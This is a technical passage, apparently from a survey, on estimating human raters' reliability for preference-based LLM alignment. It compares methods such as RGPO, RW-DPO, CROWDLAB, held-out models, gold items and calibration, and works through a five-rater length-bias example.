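### Reliability from the votes alone

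RGPO, the method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, does not use the policy in its estimates. It requires several labels per pair and estimates a three-by-three table for each rater, which gives the probability of each label (A, B or a tie) for each possible true preference. EM alternates between estimating these tables and estimating the true preferences. A rater's reliability is the average probability of a correct label over the three possible true preferences, so a rater who answers at random would score about one third.

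RGPO then removes the pairs it classifies as ties and weights the rest by how strongly the raters agree, counting reliable raters' votes more. The weight depends on the entropy of the vote, a measure of how evenly it splits. At the default setting, the formula gives 0.50 to an even split and 0.88 to a unanimous vote, so a unanimous pair counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. Most of the gain came from the estimated preferences, which reached 37.5 percent without the agreement weights. The weights alone reached only 35.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, scores rose in four of the six MultiPref comparisons but fell slightly for DPO and IPO on a stronger base model.

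Some of the benefit may come from discarding contested pairs. RGPO classified 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent for an equal-weight vote. The paper also tested a filter based on raters' stated confidence, which reached only 36.1 percent, but it removed just 4 percent of the individual labels, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer discarded as many pairs as RGPO did.

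RGPO's reliabilities were also much lower than RE-PO's on the same dataset. They averaged 0.65, with most raters between 0.5 and 0.8, whereas RE-PO's were mostly near 1. Including ties explains part of the difference, but the two methods also check raters against different references. RGPO attributes its lowest scores mainly to raters with very few labels, so a low score can reflect a lack of evidence more than poor work.

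If the estimation doesn't include a policy, a rater's score can't rise because the model memorized that rater's labels. The remaining feedback loop is through the other raters' votes. EM never lowers the likelihood, but it may stop at a local maximum. In the five-rater example, if EM starts from the majority vote, as it usually does, the first round gives the biased raters a reliability of 1 and the careful ones 0.66. Further rounds change nothing, because a rater with a reliability of 1 determines the estimated answer to every question.

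### A weight for each comparison

Because one number per rater can't capture a length bias, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give every comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label becomes

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

This is RE-PO's formula with w in place of the rater's reliability. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary DPO, setting it to ½ makes the label uninformative, and setting it to 0 reverses the label.

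With so many free weights, any policy could fit any labels, since the developer could reverse each label that the policy contradicts. The method, RW-DPO, therefore penalizes every weight below 1. Labels that the policy supports, or contradicts only mildly, keep a weight of exactly 1. In the language-model experiments, a label lost weight only if the policy contradicted it by more than 0.85 robustly estimated standard deviations of the score differences. At two standard deviations, the weight would settle at about 0.64. The penalty stops growing at low weights, so some settings allow a full reversal.

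Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Let d be the true difference in score between two responses, and suppose the developer knows it exactly. The label is equally likely to be honest or flipped. The best guess is then that a label against the higher-scoring response is a flip, and the probability that this guess is wrong is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is the probability that an honest rater would choose the lower-scoring response under the Bradley–Terry formula. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 27 percent when they differ by 1, 12 percent when they differ by 2 and 0.7 percent when they differ by 5. Finding every flip in a large dataset requires score differences of at least about the natural logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2, and few real comparisons have a difference that large.

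Flips are usually less common than honest labels, so an accusation is more likely to be wrong. If 10 percent of labels are flips and d is 2, a label that contradicts the true model is a flip with probability 0.45, so it is slightly more likely to be honest. A developer can learn much more about a rater than about a single label. When d is 1, a fully reliable rater chooses the better-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.6 does so 55 percent of the time. Two hundred labels would usually be enough to tell these two raters apart, provided that the model is correct and the errors are independent.

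RW-DPO learns its model from the same labels, so its guarantees depend on the first fit. Luo and colleagues analyze a linear model and assume that plain DPO already points in nearly the right direction. This should hold if flips are random and the data are symmetric. But even a minority of flips can break the assumption if they depend on a feature of the responses. The first fit is then biased toward that feature, and RW-DPO stays near that fit. The theory covers only a fixed number of rounds and doesn't show that further rounds improve the direction.

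Luo and colleagues saw this weakness in simulations. When flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, plain DPO had an average angle error of 0.591, and RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.566. Fitting to the correct labels gave an error of 0.153. RW-DPO did much better when the flips were few and fell only on clear-cut pairs. In that case, it found 95 percent of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the correct labels.

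Luo and colleagues also trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the labels. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. With 30 percent flipped, DPO's answers won only 34.5 percent of the time, while RW-DPO's won 55.1 percent. But RW-DPO flagged only about 31 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others, and its answers also won 52.8 percent of the time with no added flips.

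A rival method, PLC-DPO, achieved almost the same average win rate even though it corrected flipped pairs no more often than chance. The gains therefore can't come mainly from identifying incorrect labels. Responding more gently to all contradictions may account for much of the improvement. The formal guarantees don't apply to these runs, because the chosen settings reduce the weight of suspicious labels without reversing any.

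### What the guarantees require

| Method | Start | Majority | Independence of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-bootstrapped EM | Raw labels are enough | Raters are right more than half the time on average | Errors depend only on the true answer, and each round uses fresh examples |
| RE-PO | The model already matches the true preferences, but reliabilities can start anywhere | Not needed once the model is correct | Each rater is equally reliable on every pair |
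| RGPO | May decide which solution EM reaches | No guarantee that the majority is right | Raters err independently once the true preference is fixed |
| RW-DPO | The first fit points in nearly the right direction | Most labels must be reliable enough to produce that first fit | Flips may follow a feature, but only if the first fit still points the right way |

The five-rater example violates the independence condition for the first three methods, and its first fit points in the wrong direction for the fourth. More labels wouldn't help. Suppose RE-PO's model can distinguish ordinary items from length-biased ones and can assign any probability to each kind. In the correct solution, the biased raters have a reliability of 0.70 and the careful ones 0.90, and the geometric mean probability of the labels is 0.61. In the wrong solution, the model always scores the longer response higher on length-biased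 items, the biased raters have a reliability of 1.00, and the careful ones 0.66. The geometric mean is 0.77, so maximum likelihood gives the wrong solution. The fit would move to the wrong solution even if it started close to the correct answers.

RE-PO can also fail when most raters are careful. If a third careful rater replaces one of the biased ones, the repeated weighted vote from earlier reaches 97 percent accuracy, but RE-PO's best fit gives the better response a probability of only 0.49 on length-biased items. The two remaining biased raters still get a reliability of 1.00, and the careful ones get 0.90. RE-PO's formula treats each label as a separate report on the pair, so a consistent split between two groups can be fitted as honest disagreement over two equally good responses.

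## Scoring raters with held-out models and slowing the weight updates

Joint estimation uses each label twice, to fit the model and to judge the rater who gave it. A developer can separate these uses by judging raters against a model trained without some or all of their labels. In cross-fitting, the developer splits the data into parts and judges the labels in each part against a model trained on the other parts. How much holding out labels helps depends on which ones are held out. The table shows the agreement scores that raters in the five-rater example would get against several references. The second row assumes a model that can distinguish ordinary items from length-biased ones and learns the majority verdict for each kind.

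| Reference | Biased rater | Careful rater | Models to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of all five raters | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Model fitted to other items | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1 per fold |
| Vote of the other four raters | 0.88 | 0.66 | 1 per rater |
| Biased and careful raters as separate groups | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 per group |
| Frozen model fitted to the same five raters | 1.00 | 0.66 | None |
| Outside model, 70% accurate, independent errors | 0.58 | 0.66 | None |

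### Splitting by item

The weakest procedure divides the comparisons into a few folds, for example five. The developer fits a model to four of them, scores the raters on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been used for scoring. This takes five fits, each on 80 percent of the data. It prevents raters from agreeing with the model more often just because the model memorized their labels, so someone who answers at random scores about 0.50. All labels on the same pair have to go into the same fold, and preferably all pairs with the same prompt, or the model can learn the answer from a near copy.

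Splitting by item doesn't remove a rater's habits, because the same habits appear in the other folds. The biased raters' preference for length is as visible in four-fifths of the data as in all of it, so the scores in the example don't change.

Item splitting can still weaken confirmation bias. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization*, trained networks to find people's joints in sports photographs, with only 5 percent of the images labeled. They divided the unlabeled images into two fixed halves. A network trained on one half produced pseudo-labels for the other, and a new network then trained on those. The networks located 70.8 percent of joints correctly with this procedure and 67.1 percent without it, and without it they improved little or not at all after the first round. Each network started from random parameters.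 This matters for reward models too, because if a developer continues training last month's model, its parameters already reflect the labels that the split is supposed to hide.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses held-out predictions to find wrong labels in classification data. The method doesn't score raters, but it includes a useful rule for when to treat a model's prediction as evidence against a label. Four-fold cross-validation gives every example a held-out probability for each class. Each class's threshold is its average held-out probability among the examples labeled with it. A label is suspect if the example's probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. For example, if the threshold for "dog" is 0.8 and an image labeled "fox" has a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the method counts it as a mislabeled dog.

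On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels switched, removing the suspect labels before training gave about 87 percent accuracy, compared with 57 to 61 percent for ordinary training and 58 to 63 percent for Co-teaching. The whole procedure took less than three hours, while a competing method that repeats cross-validation many times took more than twenty. The flagging was less precise on ImageNet, where Northcutt and colleagues added no errors. They checked a random sample of 500 flagged images by hand and found a real problem with 58 percent of them, including images that fit more than one class. Deleting every flagged label would therefore remove many good ones.

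The proof that this method finds the errors exactly assumes that a label's chance of being wrong depends only on the true class. Length bias breaks this assumption because that chance then also depends on the responses. Even so, the thresholds would prevent some harm in the five-rater example. If the model's probabilities match the raters' average labels, it gives the longer response a probability of 0.64 on length-biased items. The threshold is about 0.81, so the method removes no labels there. A simpler rule that removed every label the model contradicts would delete all the correct labels on these items. But if the model were overconfident and gave the longer response a probability of 0.9, the threshold would rise only to 0.83, and this method would remove the correct labels too.

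Holding out data also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to Amazon reviews with a simple word-based classifier. Most of the ratings it ranked most likely to be wrong looked like real errors, but the classifier misread sarcastic reviews and flagged their correct ratings.

### How CROWDLAB balances the model against the raters

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine a held-out model with several raters' labels. They train a classifier on majority votes, using five-fold cross-validation, and then compute the probability of each possible answer as a weighted average:

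combined probability = (model weight × model's probability + Σ rater weight × rater's probability) / (model weight + Σ rater weights)

The sums cover the raters who labeled the item. With two possible answers, a rater's label counts as a probability of P for the answer they chose and 1 − P for the other, where P is the average rate at which raters match the majority vote. P is the same for everyone, so raters differ only in their weights:

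rater weight = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − b)

model weight = [1 − (1 − A) / (1 − b)] × √(average number of labels per item)

Here s is how often the rater agrees with other raters on the same items, and A is how often the held-out model matches the majority vote. The baseline b is how often always giving the most common answer would match the majority vote. In pairwise comparisons with the responses in random order, b is about 0.5, so a rater who agrees with others 80 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.6 and one who agrees half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater's final quality score is the average of the combined probability of their labels and their rate of agreement with the resulting consensus.

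Goh and colleagues tested the method on photographs with known classes. One test looked at the 100 consensus labels that each method trusted least and counted how many times more often they were wrong than labels picked at random. These are the results with the weaker of two classifiers:

| Labels per image | Agreement among raters | Held-out model alone | CROWDLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10 times | 22 times | 28 times |
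| About 50 | 44 times | 19 times | 44 times |

The held-out model was more useful than the raters' agreement when there were few labels, as in much preference data. On this measure, the model added nothing to the raters' agreement when each image had about fifty labels.

Rater weights contributed little. On a dataset built around the least accurate annotators, a version without separate rater weights found errors at 18.3 times the random rate, compared with 17.8 for the full method. The full method was somewhat better overall, but Goh and colleagues attribute most of its success to how it balances the model against the raters as a group. A developer should therefore check whether rater weights improve the model before accepting the risk of lock-in.

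All of these quantities treat the majority as correct, so CROWDLAB would make the five-rater example worse. A biased rater agrees with the others 83 percent of the time and gets a weight of 0.66, while a careful rater agrees 70 percent of the time and gets 0.40. The held-out model matches every majority vote, so it gets a weight of 2.24. When both careful raters correctly choose the shorter response, a plain average of the labels gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.60, and CROWDLAB raises it to 0.81. A biased rater ends up with a quality score of 0.95 and a careful one with 0.66. Goh and colleagues warn that overconfident classifiers can make labels look better than they are and say that held-out predictions help. But the classifier in this example is overconfident because it learned the bias from majority votes on other items, and holding out one item doesn't remove those votes from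 its training data.

### Leaving out raters and groups

Leave-one-rater-out is a stricter procedure that scores each rater against a model trained on everyone else's labels. This removes the effect of habits that only one rater has. If a single rater always prefers bulleted lists, the model used to score that rater hasn't learned the preference from their labels, so the habit no longer raises the rater's score.

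Holding out a rater's labels doesn't remove the influence of habits that other raters share, so the biased raters still outscore the careful ones by 0.88 to 0.66. The biased raters' score fell from 1.00 only because votes on some individual items were tied. When one biased rater is held out, 55 percent of the remaining labels on length-biased items still favor the longer response. A reward model generalizes across items, so if it learned one verdict for all such items, it would choose the longer response every time, and the held-out rater's score would stay at 1.00.

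The cost is one fit per rater, or 227 for a dataset the size of MultiPref. Leaving out raters in ten batches of about 23 reduces this to ten. There are two further complications:

- **Specialists.** If one rater supplied most of the labels on legal questions, a model fitted without them may know little about law. Their score then drifts toward one half, however good their work is.
- **Inherited weights.** The absent rater's labels helped to determine how much the previous model trusted everyone else. To exclude their influence completely, the developer has to recompute the other raters' weights without them.

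The developer can also divide the raters into groups, fit a model to each group's labels, and use that model to score raters in the other groups. With two groups this takes only two fits, though each model has fewer labels to learn from. If a bias is confined to one group, such as a misunderstanding in one contractor's instructions, this keeps it out of the model that scores that group.

If the three biased raters form one group and the careful pair forms the other, everyone scores 0.66. The biased raters lose their advantage. But because each group contradicts the other equally often, the developer can tell from the scores only that the two groups disagree, not which one is right.

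A random division usually doesn't achieve even this, because only one of the ten ways to divide five raters into groups of three and two separates the camps. In six of the ten, both groups contain both kinds of rater, and the biased raters outscore the careful ones in each, by 1.00 to 0.66 in the smaller group and 0.83 to 0.74 in the larger. Dividing raters by contractor, instructions or training is more likely to separate those who share a bias. Over several rounds, the first group's model sets weights in the second group, and the second group's next model sets weights in the first, so an error they share can still reinforce itself.

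### Frozen and outside models

An earlier reward model that has been frozen needs no refitting. Raters' new labels can't pull it toward their current answers, just as the stored pseudo-labels in self-training stayed fixed as the model changed. But if the same people supplied the frozen model's training data, it still reflects their shared habits. It also becomes outdated as the policy starts to produce different responses.

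If a frozen model's scores multiply the raters' weights in every round, the weights keep changing, and the careful pair loses influence as fast as it did under the updated model. It is safer to use the frozen model's scores to set the weights once.

A model trained on other people's labels is the strongest option here, because it can avoid errors specific to the developer's own raters. It doesn't need to be more accurate than the developer's model. In the example, an outside model that is right on 70 percent of items ranks the raters correctly if its errors are independent of theirs. It can also share some of their bias and still rank them correctly. The two kinds of rater tie at 0.66 when the outside model is wrong on 43 percent of length-biased items and 24 percent of ordinary ones. If it favors length more than that, with the same overall accuracy, the biased raters again score higher.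 Outside models may also have been trained on labels from people with different instructions, in which case raters lose points for following their own.

Yeh and colleagues checked labels against a committee of eight outside reward models. Of these labels, 7.1 percent matched none of the models' preferences, and another 18.7 percent matched only one to three. Together, these two groups made up just over a quarter of all the labels checked, with a share of 39 percent for harmlessness comparisons and 21 percent for helpfulness comparisons. Many of the harmlessness pairs contained two bad responses, and a reward model cannot reject both, so disagreement on harmlessness is weak evidence against a rater.

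Unanimous disagreement is stronger evidence, but it can have several causes. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs where no model supported the original label and most of the new annotators also opposed it. They classified 64 percent of these as plain mistakes. The rest involved subjective questions, different standards, or two poor responses.

The eight models also disagreed with one another on 56 percent of all pairs. A rater's score could therefore depend heavily on which outside model the developer chose, and using a committee of models reduces this risk.

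Several models fitted to the same labels provide a weaker check. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the examples. On about 25 percent of the training pairs, the models' average scores favored the response that the rater had rejected, even though every model had trained on that label. The outside committee flagged a similar share of labels, though not necessarily the same ones.

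The ten models did find many questionable labels. In a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the original rater on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs where the models supported the label most strongly, but on only 16.4 percent of the 500 where they opposed it most strongly. However, like small-loss selection, this check is better suited to random mistakes. If many raters prefer longer responses, all ten models would learn that preference, and GPT-4 may share it.

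Disagreement among the ten models wouldn't expose such a bias either. Their scores varied most on the pairs where they most strongly supported or opposed the label, and less on the pairs in between. A developer can't assume a verdict is correct just because the models give similar scores.

### Warm-up, small steps, floors and caps

A developer can also limit how quickly or how far the scores change the weights. These limits reduce the damage a wrong score can do before better evidence arrives, but they don't change the scores themselves.

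The simplest limit is a warm-up, during which every rater keeps an equal weight. If true outcomes arrive before it ends, the developer has no distorted weights to correct. If none arrive and the developer starts scoring raters against the model, the warm-up only delays the careful pair's loss of weight.

Small steps make the weights less sensitive to one unlucky round, but they slow damage and repair equally.

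A floor on the weights limits the total damage. Weights never rise under Hao and Duan's rule, so with a fixed floor every rater would eventually reach it and the weights would be equal again. A floor relative to the largest weight works better. If no rater can fall below half the largest weight, the two careful raters always keep at least 25 percent of the total weight. True outcomes can then give them a majority in ten rounds, however long the model has been the reference. The averaged labels also continue to show the disagreement, because the probability they assign to the careful raters' joint choice never falls below 0.25.

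The floor also limits good updates. If it is half the largest weight, the careful pair can hold at most 57 percent of the total weight, which is enough to decide the vote whenever they agree. If it is more than two-thirds of the largest weight, the pair can't gain a majority, even with perfect outcomes.

Caps on individual weights prevent one rater from dominating, as can happen under the inverse-distance rule in iterative filtering, but they do little against a group. The three biased raters together hold 60 percent of the weight, though each has only 20 percent. To limit their influence, the developer would have to cap the group's combined weight, which requires knowing who belongs to the group.

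TriTrust-PBRL, the signed-trust method, combines several of these limits. Hosseini and colleagues keep every trust value between −1 and 1 and can cap how far it moves in one step. Without bounds, a consistent rater's trust could grow until a few mispredicted labels dominated the reward model's updates. The method also gives low-trust raters less weight in the reward model's loss. On the simulated walking task with two reliable, two noisy and one adversarial rater, the full method reached a return of about 950. Without this weighting, it leveled off at about 550 because the noisy raters still had too much influence.

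Training also stops gradients between the reward and trust updates. The reward model's update treats the trust values as constants, and the trust update treats the model's score differences as constants. Otherwise, training could reduce the reward model's loss by shifting weight away from raters whose labels it fits badly, without improving its predictions. Hosseini and colleagues stopped these gradients in every version they compared, so their experiment doesn't show how much doing so contributes.

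Stopping the gradients doesn't break the feedback loop, because the reward model and the rater weights are still updated using each other's latest values. TriTrust-PBRL still learns the wrong ranking when most raters are adversarial. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using external anchors to settle which direction is right, but leave this to future work.

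## Correcting rater scores with gold labels, outcomes and calibration

Hosseini and colleagues leave external anchors to future work, but an anchor can be a small set of comparisons with known answers. If a model is right on 70 percent of items, about 20 such comparisons are enough to show that it hasn't learned the true ranking in reverse. Scoring each rater takes more known answers, and the result depends on how the developer chooses them and combines them with the agreement score.

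### Making and hiding gold items

A gold item is a comparison whose answer experts have settled without consulting the raters being scored. The developer mixes gold items into each rater's ordinary work, and the share the rater gets right is the rater's gold accuracy.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that golden questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the rest of the work.

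A formula from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, shows why certainty matters. Suppose a rater judges carefully on a share η of the items and flips a coin on the others. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers the first response, and q the probability that the expert does. Then

agreement with the expert = (1 + cη) / 2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

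If p and q are both 0.7 on every item, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58.0 percent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 56.4 percent of the time. Telling these two raters apart would take about 7,600 items. If p and q are both 0.95, the agreement rates are 90.5 and 82.4 percent, and about 140 items are enough.

The second requirement keeps raters from making an effort only on the gold items. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of gold item in an experiment with 90 people on the survey platform Prolific. One kind was an ordinary comparison with a clear answer. The other contained an easily spotted instruction, such as "Please select the first option". For each kind, they compared people who got every gold item right with people who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining items differed more when the gold items looked ordinary.

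To find clear comparisons with little effort, Liu, Cai and colleagues select the ones on which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then screen them. On most of the six datasets they tried, an outside reward model matched the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the items in the tenth it was most certain about.

This shortcut can bring back the feedback loop if the reward model was trained on the same raters' labels. In the five-rater example, a model that matches the raters' average labels assigns its preferred answer a probability of 0.96 on ordinary items and 0.64 on length-biased ones. The items with the highest probabilities are therefore all ordinary. On a gold set made from them, the biased raters would score 1.00 and the careful ones 0.90. Experts who screen the set could remove wrong answers, but they couldn't restore the length-biased items the model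 left out.

Items with clear answers are good for catching raters who don't read, but measuring accuracy requires a random sample of the actual work, including its difficult and misleading comparisons. A developer who wants to do both should keep two sets of items.

Difficult items also make the gold labels less reliable. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts checked 200 preference pairs about counseling. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each was right about 93 percent of the time. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators and researchers disagree 23 to 37 percent of the time in well-known preference datasets, so one researcher's opinion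 is a doubtful gold label.

Random mistakes in the gold labels pull all raters' scores toward 0.5. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a rater with an accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.82 and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. The first rater still ranks higher, but establishing this takes about twice as many items. Experts who also prefer longer responses would do more damage, because their labels would raise the biased raters' scores, just as the model does.

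Gold items become less useful over time because raters learn to recognize repeated ones and can share the answers, and because the policy's responses change until old items no longer resemble current work. The developer therefore has to retire items after limited use and draw new ones from recent responses. A larger supply also helps. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred items, partly because raters can exploit a very small set more easily.

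Even a well-hidden test affects how hard people work. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze a bonus for raters whose gold results pass a threshold. If a rater's effort were fixed above the threshold, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of gold items, n. But a longer test is more predictable, so a rater can ease off until they are only just above the threshold. The chance of failing then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 to 100 items reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Paying raters in proportion to their average gold score approaches the ideal result faster, at a rate of 1/n, but gives the company less control over effort. The same reasoning supports giving raters weights that rise smoothly with gold accuracy, rather than using a pass mark.

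### How many gold items a rater needs

For two raters with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the difference between their gold scores equals two standard errors when each has labeled

n = 4 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₁ − a₂)²

gold items. The better rater then comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, n is 30. For 0.80 and 0.75 it is about 560, because halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed. If one item in twenty is gold, a rater has to label 600 items to complete 30 gold ones and more than 11,000 to complete 560. Gold items can thus separate good raters from poor ones quite quickly, but a developer shouldn't read much into small differences.

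Liu, Wang and colleagues are pessimistic about the cost of expert checks. They calculated the lowest error any test could achieve in deciding whether a rater was careful enough. On three of four preference datasets, reducing this error to a reasonable level took between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater. A rater might produce 1,000 labels a week, so weekly checks would cover a large part of the work. They argue that a company checking this many labels could hire the experts as raters instead, but would then need someone to assess the experts.

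Their calculation assumes that an expert inspects each rater's own labels. A shared pool of gold items requires far fewer expert judgments. Checking 30 labels from each of the 227 raters in MultiPref would take 6,810 judgments, while a pool of 100 gold items takes 100, or 200 with two experts per item. However, shared items become less useful sooner because many raters see each one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking raters' consistency on repeated items instead, which requires no experts. In the five-rater example, this check would favor the biased raters, who would repeat every answer. The careful raters would repeat only 82 percent of theirs if their mistakes are random.

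A better way to reduce the number of items experts must label is to send them the ones raters disagree on. All five raters agree on about 57 percent of the items in the example, and nearly all of those labels are right. If the developer counts those labels as correct and draws gold items only from the rest, about eight gold items are as useful as 30 chosen at random. The developer should still have experts check some of the unanimous items, because raters who all share a bias can agree on the wrong label.

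Gold items are also useful for checking joint estimation. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one expertise value per rater together with the model, without gold labels. The method ranked the raters correctly in all fifteen of its main tests. But on a dataset of questions with two possible answers, it estimated a value of 0.28 for a rater whose true value was 0.9. Pairwise comparisons also have two possible answers, so a developer who used such estimates as weights could heavily discount good raters even when the ranking was correct.

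### Outcomes after deployment

Customers can decide which response is better instead of experts, as in Hao and Duan's update. There are many customers, and many products are meant to satisfy them, but one customer's choice is a noisy measure of the general preference. If each choice matches that preference 80 percent of the time, the careful raters score 0.74 and the biased ones 0.62, and telling them apart takes about 120 customer choices instead of 30 gold items.

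The outcome also has to be tied to a particular comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that developers can learn almost nothing about an individual rater from a finished model's overall performance, because they pool that rater's labels with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data, and measure the resulting model on dozens of metrics. A customer's choice between the same two responses the rater saw avoids this problem.

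Such choices are rarely a random sample. A customer usually sees only the response the system selected, and only some customers react to it. Suppose the developer learns the outcome for half of the ordinary items but only a tenth of the length-biased ones, perhaps because few people complain about padding. The biased raters are then right on 92 percent of the observed items and the careful ones on 90 percent, so scoring by outcomes wrongly ranks the biased raters higher.

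If the developer knows how likely each outcome was to be observed, weighting each observed outcome by the inverse of that probability removes the distortion. An ordinary item would count twice and a length-biased one ten times, and the biased raters' score would return to 0.70. This fails if some kind of item has no chance of being observed, because weighting can't replace missing outcomes. A simpler method is to choose some comparisons at random and show both responses to randomly chosen customers. Even then, customers who skim may also favor length, and the developer has to decide whether their immediate choice is the preference that matters.

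If the developer scores raters against the model while waiting for outcomes, the careful pair loses weight. A warm-up with equal weights prevents this. After a long delay, the outcomes describe an earlier policy's responses, and some of the raters may have left.

### Blended and corrected scores

If a developer averages a rater's accuracy on a few gold items with their score on thousands of ordinary ones, giving gold accuracy a weight of g, a biased rater scores 1 − 0.3g and a careful one 0.66 + 0.24g. The careful rater comes first only when g exceeds 0.63. Pooling all the items would give gold a weight equal to its share of the work, normally a few percent.

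Blending is weak because it keeps the error in the agreement score and merely dilutes it. The developer can instead use the gold items to measure that error and subtract it:

corrected score = agreement on all items + average over gold items of (correct − agrees)

For each gold item, "correct" is 1 if the rater's label matches the gold label, and "agrees" is 1 if it matches the model's verdict. Each is 0 otherwise.

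| Score | Biased rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Blend with 10% gold | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Blend with 50% gold | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Corrected | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The corrected score is unbiased if the gold items are a random sample of the work, even if the model is poor. With a random sample, the rater's expected agreement with the model is the same on the gold items as on all items. The first term and the "agrees" part of the second therefore cancel on average, which leaves the rater's accuracy.

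The correction works only if the model treats gold items like any others. If the developer trains the model on the gold labels, it will be right on those items, so a rater will agree with it exactly when the rater is correct, and the correction will have no effect. The correction also fails, less obviously, if the training data include a rater's ordinary labels but not their labels on gold items. Memorization then raises agreement only on the ordinary items, and the correction can't remove that increase. Using predictions from held-out models avoids both problems.

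An unbiased score can still be imprecise. The difference between "correct" and "agrees" is zero wherever the model is right, and 1 or −1 wherever it is wrong, so a weak model makes the correction noisy. For a careful rater in the example, the variance per gold item is 0.24, compared with 0.09 for gold accuracy alone. Using the thousands of ordinary labels therefore makes the estimate worse here, and separating the careful raters from the biased ones takes about 45 gold items with the correction, compared with 30 without it.

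Statisticians know this kind of correction as prediction-powered inference. A tuned version limits how much the estimate relies on the model:

tuned score = gold accuracy + λ × (agreement on all items − agreement on gold items)

Setting λ to 1 gives the corrected score, and setting it to 0 gives gold accuracy alone. The term in brackets is zero on average, so any λ fixed in advance keeps the score unbiased. When ordinary labels far outnumber gold ones, the variance is lowest at

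λ = covariance of "correct" and "agrees" / variance of "agrees"

and it then equals the variance of gold accuracy multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between "correct" and "agrees". The developer can estimate λ from the gold items, preferably pooled over many raters, because an estimate from one rater's 30 items would be unstable.

For the careful raters, the best λ is 0.16, which reduces the variance by only 6 percent. For the biased raters there is no gain, because they always agree with the model, so their agreement doesn't indicate which of their labels are right. Gold accuracy alone is therefore practically as good in the five-rater example.

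Ordinary labels help much more when the model is accurate. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of items and its errors are independent of those made by the raters with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.75. If each rater has given enough ordinary labels for their rate of agreement with the model to be known almost exactly, the number of gold items needed falls from 560 to about 160 with the plain correction and 140 with the tuned one. As a rough guide, under the same assumptions, the plain correction beats gold alone for a rater with an accuracy of 0.80 only if the model is right on more than about 83 percent of items. For a rater at 0.90, the threshold is just over 90 percent.

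### Calibration within each kind of item

The developer can also use the ordinary items by scoring each label with the probability the model assigns to it, rather than marking it right or wrong based on whether it matches the model's prediction. A label with a 60 percent probability of being right under the model scores 0.6, and the rater's score is the average over all their labels.

The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that responses with a probability of 0.7 are better 70 percent of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use weather forecasts to show how an average can hide errors. One forecast gives sun, rain and snow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose the two forecasts are equally common, and it rains on 20 percent of the days with the first and 40 percent of the days with the second. Overall,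 it rains on 30 percent of the days with a rain forecast of 0.3, even though both forecasts give the wrong probability of rain.

Thies and colleagues define a stricter standard that would expose this error by comparing days with the same full forecast. This standard doesn't help with pairwise comparisons, because one response's probability determines the other's. In the five-rater example, a model that gives its verdict a probability of 0.7 on every item still passes the stricter test, since it is right 70 percent of the time. But it is always right on ordinary items and always wrong on length-biased ones. To detect this pattern, the developer has to divide the items by something other than the model's probability.

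The table shows how the raters' scores change with different probabilities. The "partial clue" is a feature such as repeated text, which here appears in 80 percent of length-biased items and 10 percent of ordinary ones. The developer uses gold items to find out how often the model is right on items with and without the clue.

| Probability the model gives its own verdict | Biased rater | Careful rater |
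|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every item | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Matches the raters' labels: 0.96 on ordinary items, 0.64 on length-biased ones | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Calibrated with a partial clue: 0.91 without it, 0.23 with it | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Calibrated within each kind: 1 on ordinary items, 0 on length-biased ones | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The score equals a rater's true accuracy if the model's probabilities are right and the rater's label is independent of the true answer, given everything the model uses to compute its probability. Knowing the label then adds nothing to the model's estimate of which response is better, so the probability that the label is right is the probability the model gave it.

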